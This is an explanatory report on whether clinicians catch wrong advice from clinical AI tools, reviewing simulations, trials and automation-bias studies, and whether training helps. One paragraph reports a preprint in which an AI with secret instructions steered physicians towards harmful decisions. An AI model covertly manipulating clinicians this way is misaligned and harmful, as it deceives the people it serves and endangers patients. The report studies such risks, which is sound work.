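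It is hard to find good evidence that any of these arrangements reduces wrong recommendations. Health Education England explains that the NHS proposals draw on a literature review and interviews, so they reflect what informed people consider useful. Asking engineers after a placement whether they understand clinicians better would not show whether they now handle missing patient weights differently. A more direct test would be to send half of a group of engineers to a ward, then give all of them the same flawed prescribing data and count the flaws each half finds. No well-known study has done this. The safety officer role is the easiest to justify without such a test, because someone has to examine each hazard and sign for the result, but an officer can complete a hazard log and still miss a hazard.

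### Should clinicians lead the team instead?

Others argue that engineers do not need to learn medicine if clinicians join or lead the development team. A doctor or pharmacist has years of experience that an engineer could not gain in a placement, and time on a ward takes engineers away from testing the software.

Tokgöz and colleagues studied what clinicians want from antibiotic software using a Delphi study, a repeated survey in which participants see the group's earlier answers. Seventy-seven German experts took part in the first round and 36 in the second, and more than three-quarters worked in hospitals or other health services. The panel strongly agreed that future users must help design and introduce such systems, and that the software should list an equivalent alternative in case the patient is allergic to the first drug or cannot tolerate it.

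Clinicians and researchers differed over details that affect whether a prescription is usable. Of the 63 participants from clinical practice, 76.2% fully agreed that recommendations should be complete, including the dose and length of treatment, compared with five of the 14 researchers (35.7%). The nurse giving the drug needs to know when to stop, but a developer might see choosing the antibiotic as the hard part and the length of the course as a detail to add later.

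Tokgöz and colleagues also cite an Austrian hospital where an attempt to introduce a decision support system failed because its developers did not know how the hospital worked. The lack of cooperation with clinical staff also meant that the staff did not see how the system could help them. The project resumed only after the developers had adapted the system. This supports involving clinicians, but it would equally support having developers spend time at the hospital before they start.

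Waldock and colleagues tested Ask Eolas, a tool built on clinicians' own guidance. It is an LLM that searches a hospital's antibiotic guidelines and answers with links to the relevant sections. The researchers randomly assigned 45 prescribers at a London teaching hospital to consult the guidelines through Ask Eolas, through an existing app or as PDFs. The participants prescribed for simulated cases that the hospital's infection specialists had helped to write, and their prescriptions had to match the guidelines on drug, route, dose, duration and local resistance.

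All 15 participants using Ask Eolas prescribed accurately, compared with 9 of 15 using the app and 7 of 15 using the PDFs. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for both comparisons. Recalculating Fisher's exact test from these counts gives about 0.02 against the app and 0.002 against the PDFs. Both differences are still statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Most errors with the PDFs involved the dose or duration, the details that the German clinicians had wanted software to include.

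The specialists contributed realistic cases and a clear standard for judging the answers, which engineers could not have supplied alone. But the study compared ways of consulting guidelines and did not compare tools built with and without clinicians' help. It was also a small simulation at one hospital. Waldock and colleagues acknowledge that complex patients sometimes need treatment that departs from the guideline, but their scoring would have counted this as an error.

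Clinicians can also ask for features that make errors harder to catch. The German panel strongly agreed that the software should give precise recommendations and direct instructions on what to do. That is understandable on a busy ward, but Mrs Hale's doctor signed a precise, ready-made order without checking it. A team that builds whatever clinicians request may give them a convenient tool that they rarely question.

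The choice of clinicians also matters. The experts who trained Watson did not work under the same conditions as its users in Denmark or South Korea. A panel of infection specialists might design an excellent tool for people like themselves but overlook the needs of a midwife without a laboratory. Including the people who will use the software reduces this risk, although they may struggle to make themselves understood. Maas and colleagues, who brought together 22 clinical and AI professionals, warn that the two fields may lack a common language.

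Engineers need to know something about clinical work even when clinicians lead, because clinicians can only answer the questions they are asked. Many of the choices engineers make look technical, such as how to fill in a patient's missing weight, and they may see no reason to raise them. They can recognise that this choice can change a patient's dose without knowing how to treat atrial fibrillation. A short clinical placement and some past incidents caused by bad data could plausibly teach them this. Clinicians should still decide how old a recorded weight can safely be, or how to score a missed allergy against a short course of antibiotics.

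## Whether clinicians notice wrong treatment advice

Software built by well-informed developers will still make mistakes, and prescribers will have to catch them. In published estimates, clinicians resist wrong advice from about 40% to about 90% of the time. Much of the research concerns diagnosis, often from scans. Studies in which clinicians chose treatments are a better guide to prescribing, because a doctor can diagnose atrial fibrillation correctly and still prescribe the wrong dose of apixaban.

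### Sepsis doses in a simulated intensive-care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) took 38 intensive-care physicians through a ward round of six simulated patients with sepsis. Each patient was a mannequin with a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, and a researcher played the bedside nurse. The physicians set the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and the vasopressor noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

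For each patient, the physician first chose both doses, rated her confidence and said whether she wanted help from a senior colleague. She then saw the AI's doses, with explanations such as the five pieces of patient data that had most influenced the recommendation. She said how much she agreed and set her doses again. Finally, the researchers asked whether she would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically. This question distinguished a difference of opinion from a belief that the AI's dose would endanger the patient.

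The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. They told the physicians that the AI had performed well on past data but had not yet been trialled on new patients. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, starting with a safe one to establish some trust. The unsafe ones were for far too much or too little of one or both treatments. One was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

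In 228 trials, physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75 to 91%) and 29% of the 152 safe ones (21 to 37%). They could clearly tell the two apart, although stopping safe advice also has drawbacks. The figure in the paper's abstract, that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, includes physicians who asked for senior help instead of stopping it. Physicians stopped about 63 of the unsafe recommendations, referred about seven to a senior colleague and let about six through.

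The advice also affected the doses that physicians chose for themselves. They changed at least one dose in 46% of trials. After unsafe advice, the vasopressor dose moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues also calculated how far each physician moved towards the AI:

Influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (AI's dose − first dose)

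Suppose a physician first chooses a dose of 0.10, the AI proposes 0.50, and she settles on 0.18. The AI's influence is the change in her dose divided by the gap between her first dose and the AI's, which is 0.08 ÷ 0.40, or 0.2. She could truthfully say that she had stopped the AI's dose, even though she almost doubled her own. Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion.

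#### Where the physicians looked

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the 38 physicians looked. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 960 times when the advice was unsafe, 37% more than the 700 times when it was safe. But they did not look more often at the AI's explanations, the chart, the monitor or the patient. Festor and colleagues saw no outward sign that the physicians were trying to work out why the advice was wrong.

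That may have been sensible, because an extreme dose needs little investigation and the physicians had already studied the chart to choose their own dose. It would not have helped with Mrs Hale, because her doctor could not have learned from the 5 mg figure alone that it was based on a two-year-old weight. The physicians in the gaze data were also fairly junior. Only six of the 19 were senior, compared with just over half of the full sample.

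#### Persuasion by the nurse

In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made as many as three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about stopping the AI. Physicians kept to their decision 95% of the time. Two physicians, both junior, decided to stop an unsafe recommendation but then let it go ahead. Two people are too few to show how often this would happen on a ward. The pressure was also mild, because it came from a researcher reading a script rather than a consultant the junior doctor had to work with the next day.

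#### How far the 83% can be applied

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated how often physicians would stop unsafe advice, because the unsafe doses were so extreme. They had good reason to use extreme doses. Nobody knows the exact best dose in sepsis, and the physicians' own first doses for the same patient varied widely, so a moderately high dose would not have been a clear error. An independent panel of intensive-care specialists confirmed that the unsafe doses were inappropriate. Mrs Hale's 5 mg, by contrast, is the dose most patients on apixaban take. Specialists' success in spotting extreme doses is weak evidence that a busy doctor would question a common one.

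Earlier experiments on treatment advice mostly used written cases. In 2023, members of the Imperial College team reported that AI advice significantly shifted doctors' doses for sepsis in such cases. Older studies of prescribing software, such as the alert experiment cited in *Black Box Warning*, usually counted medication errors, which works when there is an agreed right prescription. Asking physicians what they would stop let the Imperial College team study a treatment that has no agreed right prescription.

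### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

A doctor who misses an error when she prescribes might still notice later that her patients are not responding as the AI predicted. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw, one after another, 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

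The classification did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered if they received the drug and 20% if they did not, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group of patients from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

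The table shows how many of the 30 patients in each group the average physician treated and how many recoveries she could expect to see at those rates.

| Experiment and AI label | Treated | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | Average rating | Right rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, high sensitivity | 27 | 19 of 27 | 1 of 3 | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, low sensitivity | 17 | 12 of 17 | 3 of 13 | 51.0 | 50 |
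| Second, high sensitivity | 23 | 16 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, low sensitivity | 11 | 8 of 11 | 13 of 19 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld an effective drug from 44% of the patients labelled as having low sensitivity. On average, they rated the drug's effectiveness in that group almost exactly right, but they wrongly thought it worked better in the other group. In the second experiment, they thought an ineffective drug had a substantial effect in both groups, and again rated it higher in the group for which the AI had predicted a good response.

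By following the labels, the physicians produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. In the first experiment, about five more patients recovered in the high-sensitivity group than in the other because more of them had received the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to ignore the totals and compare recoveries among treated patients in the two groups. Judging the drug itself also required a comparison with untreated patients, but in the first experiment each physician left only about three patients untreated in the high-sensitivity group. Vinas and colleagues link this to causal illusion, the tendency to credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway. The illusion is strongest when people treat often and patients often recover.

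The physicians' ratings are better evidence of a failure to learn than their treatment choices are. The choices cover all 60 patients, including the first few, when the label was the only information available and following it was reasonable. The physicians gave their ratings after they had seen every outcome.

The researchers asked physicians about the AI's reliability only in the first experiment. The average answer was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Physicians who thought the AI less reliable, or who had a less favourable attitude to AI in general, did not treat the two groups noticeably more alike, so mild scepticism evidently did not lead them to test the labels.

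The task was very different from ordinary medicine. The disease was invented and there were no patient histories, so the physicians had no medical knowledge to set against the label, and they could only treat or not treat. They took part through a survey website and reported their own profession. The researchers did not tell them whether the AI had been validated, and Vinas and colleagues think many probably assumed it had. It is also unclear how much the result depended on the labels coming from an AI. An earlier version, which did not stress that an AI had made the classification, found the same pattern among members of the public. Neither version included a group that received the labels from a human expert.

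### Harmful advice in working clinics

The two sets of experiments used invented patients. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators reviewed advice that an LLM had given to clinicians in African primary care. They judged that 115 responses (7.8%) included potentially harmful recommendations, with 37 raising major safety concerns and 78 minor ones. Clinicians appeared to have followed this advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42, and not at all in 48 (42%).

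The 42% is much worse than the 83% in the intensive-care simulation, but the two figures measure different things. A clinician might not act on harmful advice because she recognises the danger, because the clinic has run out of the drug, or because she never read that far. The 42% could therefore overstate how often clinicians noticed. It could also understate how good their judgement was, if some had reasons for following the advice that the evaluators could not see. Still, while treating real patients on a normal working day, the clinicians apparently followed more than half of the harmful recommendations at least in part.

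Clinicians do far worse when an AI is instructed to mislead them. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, reports that 225 physicians made harmful decisions at 49% of decision points when an AI had secret instructions to steer them towards harm, compared with 2% when the same AI steered them towards correct care. Ordinary errors, such as an outdated weight, involve no deliberate persuasion, so this result should not be used to estimate how clinicians respond to them.

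### Why the rates differ so much

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) also helps with the comparison, although it concerns the next step after a scan rather than the choice of a drug. In the study, 20 radiology residents read written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. The residents chose between a biopsy, more imaging, short-term follow-up and routine screening.

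| Study | Wrong advice | Share of all advice | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues | Extreme doses for sepsis | 33% | Physician stopped it | 83% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, advanced residents | Wrong cancer risk | About 50% | Resident still chose the right next step | 89% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early-stage residents | Wrong cancer risk | About 50% | Resident still chose the right next step | 45% |
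| *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* | Potentially harmful LLM advice | 8% | Clinician did not act on it | 42% |

The studies differ in several ways, so the gap between any two of their rates cannot be attributed to a single cause. Separate evidence supports some of the likely causes.

#### The size and plausibility of the error

Clinicians can easily see an error when the recommendation itself looks abnormal, but one that looks ordinary can be just as harmful. For example, a standard dose of penicillin could kill a patient who is severely allergic to it. How often clinicians detect abnormal doses is therefore not a measure of how often they detect dangerous ones.

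The evaluators judged that 99% of all AI responses in the African clinics agreed with local guidelines, so most of the 115 harmful recommendations must have appeared in responses judged to agree. A clinician who checked only whether the advice broadly followed the guidelines would have missed most of the harmful recommendations.

Plausible explanations can make an AI's error harder to reject. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 medical students, found that misleading AI explanations significantly lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The participants were novices making diagnoses, so the size of the effect may not carry over to experienced prescribers. Chanda and colleagues found a similar pattern with citations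 among qualified doctors.

What researchers count as an error also matters, because a single detection rate for all mistakes would not show how often clinicians miss the ones that affect the patient's treatment. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025), a survey of 142 general-practice trainees, separated ChatGPT-4o's mistakes into right answers with flawed explanations, wrong answers whose explanations contradict the facts, and wrong answers with correct explanations. If an LLM recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban for Mrs Hale but wrongly gives her kidney function as the reason, she gets the right dose but the doctor learns something false. If it correctly lists the three conditions for the lower dose but wrongly recommends 5 mg, a doctor who reads only the explanation will find nothing wrong.

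#### Deciding before seeing the advice

Every physician in the intensive-care simulation examined the patient and decided on a dose before seeing the AI's dose, so they could compare an extreme recommendation with their own figure. The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw the AI's label before each decision and had no decision of their own to compare it with.

The order probably explains part of the difference, but neither team varied it to test this. The evidence that order matters comes from other tasks, such as the experiment with trainee teachers. Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians making skin diagnoses deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first. But the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues often gave up correct answers even though they had decided first.

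Doctors' knowledge of the system may also matter. The intensive-care physicians had heard that their AI had not yet been trialled on new patients, which was a reason to be careful. Vinas and colleagues suggest that their participants might have given more weight to the outcomes if the AI had been labelled "experimental".

#### Feedback from outcomes

Physicians in the online experiments saw each outcome immediately, 60 times in a row, and nothing else about the patients varied. This was better feedback than prescribers get in practice, but the physicians still did not learn that the labels were wrong.

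On a ward, the outcome may come months later, and a different doctor may see it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of patients like Mrs Hale have a serious bleed each year on the correct dose of apixaban, and 3% on the full dose. A doctor with 20 such patients would see a bleed about every 30 months if she always prescribed correctly, and about every 20 months if she always followed the faulty software. She could not tell the difference from memory. A health service with 5,000 such patients would expect 100 bleeds a year with correct prescribing and 150 with the faulty software, and its analysts could find the excess if they looked.

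The Epic Sepsis Model supports the same conclusion. Sánchez notes that clinicians can recognise an explicit contradiction at the bedside, but that routine use of the model did not reveal that its predictions had become unreliable across the patient population. An external evaluation was needed to show this.

#### Experience

Experience made the largest difference among residents in the breast-imaging study. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was correct, but in only 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%. Early-stage residents' accuracy fell most for cancers, from 92% to 48% when the AI wrongly made a cancer look less likely, though each of those percentages is based on only 25 decisions.

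None of the residents judged the cases without AI. The early-stage residents' 32-point drop therefore combines the benefit of correct estimates with the harm of wrong ones, and they might have made some of the same mistakes without AI.

Ratings of the AI suggest that many early-stage residents had some doubt about its wrong estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave a median confidence of 4 to correct estimates and 3 to wrong ones, while advanced residents gave 5 and 1. Many early-stage residents seem to have begun to notice the errors but lacked the knowledge or assurance to check the estimates or decide to override them.

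In intensive care, junior physicians stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations and seniors stopped 83%, a difference that was not statistically significant. (These figures don't quite fit the overall rate of 83%, which should lie between them.) Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. When Festor and colleagues included those requests, juniors had stopped or referred 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. A junior doctor who can reach a senior colleague may be as safe as that colleague, but may not be able to reach one at night.

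In other studies, experience did little to protect clinicians from wrong advice. The physicians in the online experiments had practised for more than ten years on average and made the same mistakes as the public. Barrit and colleagues found that clinical experience had no clear benefit when an AI was steering physicians towards harm. Dratsch and colleagues found that even very experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when shown wrong suggestions.

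Experience may help when it gives the doctor a firm expectation of the right answer. All the advanced residents had completed a dedicated rotation in breast imaging, which may matter more than their extra years as doctors. A doctor with twenty years in medicine would have no such expectation about an invented drug. By the same reasoning, a cardiologist who adjusts apixaban doses every week should be harder to mislead about Mrs Hale than an equally senior surgeon who rarely prescribes it.

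#### Time pressure

Festor and colleagues planned for about seven minutes per patient and set no time limit on individual decisions, so their 83% rate is for specialists who could take their time. They acknowledge that a simulation suite cannot reproduce the competing demands of a real unit.

There are general reasons to expect hurried doctors to miss more wrong AI advice. Sánchez writes that people can hold only about four items in mind at once, which limits how many possibilities a doctor can weigh under pressure, and that attention declines with fatigue, interruptions and a heavy caseload. This does not show how much more wrong advice they would miss.

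The effect of time pressure probably depends on the error. A physician can reject a tenfold overdose in a second, so haste should make little difference. But weighing Mrs Hale takes a few minutes and a working scale, and doctors with a full waiting room tend to skip such steps. Time pressure therefore probably does the most damage when the error looks plausible.

#### The rarity of errors

A third of the recommendations in the intensive-care simulation were unsafe, and about half of the estimates in the breast-imaging study were wrong. Participants who encounter an error every few minutes have good reason to keep checking for them. But in the African clinics, 2.5% of responses raised major safety concerns, so a clinician could go for days without encountering one.

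In laboratory searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Reviewing a prescription is a different task, but clinicians could plausibly also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, especially after months of correct advice. This might contribute to the low rate in the African clinics, although those clinicians also faced subtler errors and had less time. A simulation could separate the effect of rarity from these other causes by giving two groups of doctors the same faulty recommendations, mixed with a few correct ones for the first group and dozens for the second.

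Such an experiment would take a lot of physicians' time. The intensive-care team needed 228 trials to observe 76 responses to unsafe advice. If only one recommendation in 40 had been unsafe, they would have needed 3,040 trials, or 80 patients for each of the 38 physicians. At seven minutes per patient, each physician would have spent more than nine hours in simulation.

### Measuring detection in ordinary practice

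After every recommendation in the simulation, a researcher asked the intensive-care physicians whether they would stop it, which was itself a prompt to check. Nobody asked Mrs Hale's doctor, and signing the order took less effort than thinking about it. Better mannequins would not remove this difference between simulation and practice. A simulation of this kind can show whether doctors are able to recognise unsafe advice when asked, but they may do so much less often when nobody asks.

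The physicians in the simulation also made only one decision per patient. On a ward, a doctor who starts a dose can watch the blood pressure and change the treatment within the hour, which might correct some of the decisions that a simulation counts as failures. A wrong dose of apixaban gives no such early sign. Written cases leave out even more, because the writer has already decided which facts matter. A case that gives Mrs Hale's current weight, for example, doesn't test whether a clinician would think to weigh her.

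Most of these experiments test commission errors and provide much less information about omissions.

Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. Researchers need to measure reliance where clinicians work, because performance in the laboratory can be better or worse than performance in practice. Festor and colleagues cite a kidney-injury alert that did well on past data but worsened patients' outcomes when hospitals used it.

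To find out whether its doctors notice wrong advice, a hospital could begin with its own prescribing records. The software would store each recommendation, the data behind it, the final order and the reason for any change. Independent pharmacists would then review a random sample of recommendations, including those that doctors accepted, without knowing what the doctor did. Incident reports cannot replace this review because they contain only the errors that somebody found. If staff report 20 wrong doses in a year, they may have found most of the errors (20 of 25) or only a small share (20 of 200).

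The reviewers would also need information that is missing from the record. A pharmacist who judges Mrs Hale's order from her chart will approve 5 mg, just as the first pharmacist did. For at least part of the sample, someone has to weigh the patients and find out what they buy at the chemist and what they take at home.

Even a careful review may not reveal why a doctor changed an order. She may have noticed the AI's error, or she may always prescribe the lower dose to thin patients. Short interviews soon after the decision could help. It could also help to have a random half of prescribers record a first choice before seeing the AI's recommendation, then compare how often final orders in each half match the AI's wrong recommendations.

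Planting errors in the live system would be the clearest way to measure whether doctors notice wrong advice, but no wrong dose could be allowed to reach a patient. A hospital could occasionally show a wrong recommendation and have the software block the order once the doctor signs it, before it reaches the pharmacy. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto baggage screeners' monitors. The hospital would need ethical approval, staff who had agreed to take part and a block that never failed. Doctors who knew about the test might also check more carefully than usual, so the hospital would have to plant errors rarely and continue for months.

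## Whether training makes clinicians better at catching errors

Testing whether training helps clinicians catch wrong AI advice requires comparing trained and untrained clinicians on the same wrong advice, and no published trial appears to have done this. The clinical trials cited on both sides of the argument enrolled only physicians who had already taken a training course. The most useful comparisons come from outside medicine. They suggest that encountering a system's errors in practice protects people better than a warning does, at least against the kind of error they have encountered.

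### The trial most often cited against training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the trial that NEJM Clinician summarised and that Patel takes as proof that education is the wrong remedy. It took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 participants, who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The entry criteria on ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* required at least 10 hours of training, including hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content.

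Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to recommendations without planted errors. The other half had access to recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The researchers intended these errors to be subtle but detectable by a trained doctor. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

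| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The two rows are not independent findings, because the overall score depended heavily on the final diagnosis. The scoring rules on MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* gave 18 points for the most accurate final diagnosis and one for each correct supporting or opposing finding.

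The averages probably understate the harm from wrong advice, because they include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three cases must have been about 28 points rather than 14. The averages also include any physicians who never opened the recommendations and so could not have been misled by them.

Trained physicians are therefore still vulnerable to wrong advice. But both groups had taken the course, so the trial cannot show what effect it had. That would require a comparison with untrained physicians. If wrong advice lowered their scores by 28 points, the course would have halved the harm; if by 14, the same drop as in the trained group, it would have made no difference; and if by only 7, it would have made physicians easier to mislead, perhaps by making them more comfortable with ChatGPT.

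Patel describes the gap as a "14-percentage-point reduction from AI exposure", but both groups had access to ChatGPT, and only the quality of its advice differed.

The trial had no group working without AI. Some physicians who saw a flawed recommendation would have missed the diagnosis even without it, and part of the 14-point gap may reflect their lack of a sound recommendation to help them.

### The companion trial

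An earlier trial by the same university is sometimes cited in favour of training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 physicians in Pakistan, of whom 58 finished. All of them took a 20-hour course that covered how to recognise AI errors, according to the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS). The researchers then randomly assigned them to diagnose up to six cases with either GPT-4o and conventional resources or conventional resources alone.

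The physicians with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case. This comparison measures the effect of giving an LLM to physicians who were already trained. The paper nevertheless concludes that the result underscores "the critical need for AI education". The trial's registration (Akhtar, 2025, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*) shows that the plan was to train every doctor, so the design could not show whether untrained doctors would gain as much.

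Physicians from another trial cannot reliably stand in for the untrained group missing from the Pakistani trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians who had not taken the Pakistani course, some of whom used LLMs less than once a month, had a median score of 76% with an LLM and 74% without. The estimated benefit was 2 points (−4 to 8), compared with 27.5 for the trained physicians. But physicians without AI scored 74% in this trial and 43% in the Pakistani trial, so the Pakistani group had far more room to improve. The trials also recruited different people, and randomisation within each trial does not make physicians comparable across trials.

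GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it, so they must have passed over some of its good answers. LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, says these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. Trained physicians can evidently add something to an LLM's answer, but this trial had no planted errors, so it does not measure how often they caught wrong advice.

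### Why confidence is not detection

Most courses are much shorter than 20 hours, and their organisers usually evaluate them with a questionnaire. *Beyond the Black Box* (Stephenson, Daum and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-minute workshop for internal medicine residents at the Mayo Clinic, which replaced one session of a journal club. After ten minutes on the limits of LLMs and on writing prompts, each resident asked an LLM of her choice about an invented patient and compared its answer with the answers one or two colleagues had received. The answers often differed, so the residents had already seen why they needed a method for judging them when the teacher introduced one.

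The method has three checks. The resident first tests whether the answer is stable by rephrasing the prompt and asking for a justification and a statement of uncertainty. She then compares the claims with guidelines or other trusted sources, and finally considers whether the advice suits this patient. Mrs Hale's order would have passed the first two checks. The dose software would have proposed 5 mg however often the doctor asked, and the drug label supports 5 mg for a patient of 82 who weighs 68 kg. The third check might have led the doctor to weigh Mrs Hale, if she had assessed her in person instead of relying on the record.

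Before the workshop, 32 of 53 residents (60.4%) said they were confident that they could critically appraise AI output. Afterwards, 35 of 44 (79.5%) did. The surveys were anonymous, so Stephenson and colleagues could not match each resident's answers before and after. They also ran no significance tests. If nine residents who lacked confidence had skipped the second survey and nobody else had changed their answer, the figure would still have risen to 32 of 44 (73%). Dropout alone could explain about 12 of the 19 percentage points.

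Even a real rise in confidence would not show that the residents had become better at catching errors, because nobody tested whether they would reject a wrong recommendation. A resident can become more confident because she has learned a method, whether or not she will use it when she is busy. Confidence could also do harm if she believes she would notice an error and so spends less time looking for one. The survey is somewhat reassuring because concern about inaccurate AI predictions also rose, from 69.8% to 88.6%, but this too is a measure of attitude rather than of the ability to catch errors.

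People may also be poor judges of how AI has affected their thinking. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on the capabilities and limits of AI, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after working through it with a chatbot. Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate.

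Overall accuracy rose, most among the students who started out weakest. All the students had heard the lecture, so it is unknown whether more than 26 would have got worse without it. Hayden and colleagues propose combining such lectures with AI case practice and a debriefing by teachers.

### Practice with a system that fails

The lung-scan experiment by He and colleagues is the closest thing to a randomised comparison in a medical task. Novices who had trained with AI rejected its wrong predictions about as often as those who had trained without it. But the training taught them to read scans and was not designed to teach them to catch the AI's mistakes.

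Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have tested such training directly with engineering students, who supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The system kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within safe limits. When something broke, a computer aid raised an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check the aid's diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. They also had other small tasks to do at the same time, so they had to divide their attention between those and checking.

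The aid could fail by raising no alarm, which invited omission errors, or by naming the wrong fault, which invited commission errors.

#### Warning people compared with letting them meet the failure

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 students, one of whom was later excluded. The experimenters told all the students that a diagnostic aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults. The aid worked perfectly for the other students. The experiment therefore compared a warning alone with a warning plus practice, which is close to what advocates of AI literacy and advocates of rehearsal disagree about.

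The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly before missing one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the gap had almost disappeared (22% against 18%), apparently because the warned students had learned from the first miss.

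At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and about 74% of the students followed it, divided almost equally between the two groups. Practice with missed alarms had made people watch the system more closely when no alarm sounded, but it had not made them check the aid's diagnoses. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit, but an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe supports the same interpretation because it found the reverse pattern. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but an exploratory analysis found no sign that they watched the system more closely when no alarm had sounded.

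#### How long the lesson lasts

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used the same simulation with 88 students. All the students had first learned to find and repair the faults by hand and passed a test. The researchers again warned everyone to cross-check the aid's diagnoses. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

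Nine of the 44 students (20.4%) who had not previously experienced the aid failing followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 (4.5%) who had. The difference is statistically significant, but would not have been with one more error in the second group. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference.

The early failure lowered students' trust in the aid, which recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned. In the longer sessions, students who had experienced a failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. This result is encouraging for trainers, although the session lasted only about two hours. It is also another reason not to evaluate a course by asking people how much they trust AI.

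Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not looked at every reading they needed. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A prescriber could make the same mistake by opening Mrs Hale's weight chart and looking at the entry without noticing that it was two years old. A training exercise that gives credit for opening the chart would mark the prescriber as having checked.

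#### How much carries over to prescribing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, note that between 21% and 75% of participants in two of these experiments followed a wrong diagnosis. They also describe a study of professional pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft, in which correct advice improved decisions and wrong advice made them worse than no advice. The pilots followed the wrong advice even when the way the aircraft felt contradicted it, so the problem is not confined to students.

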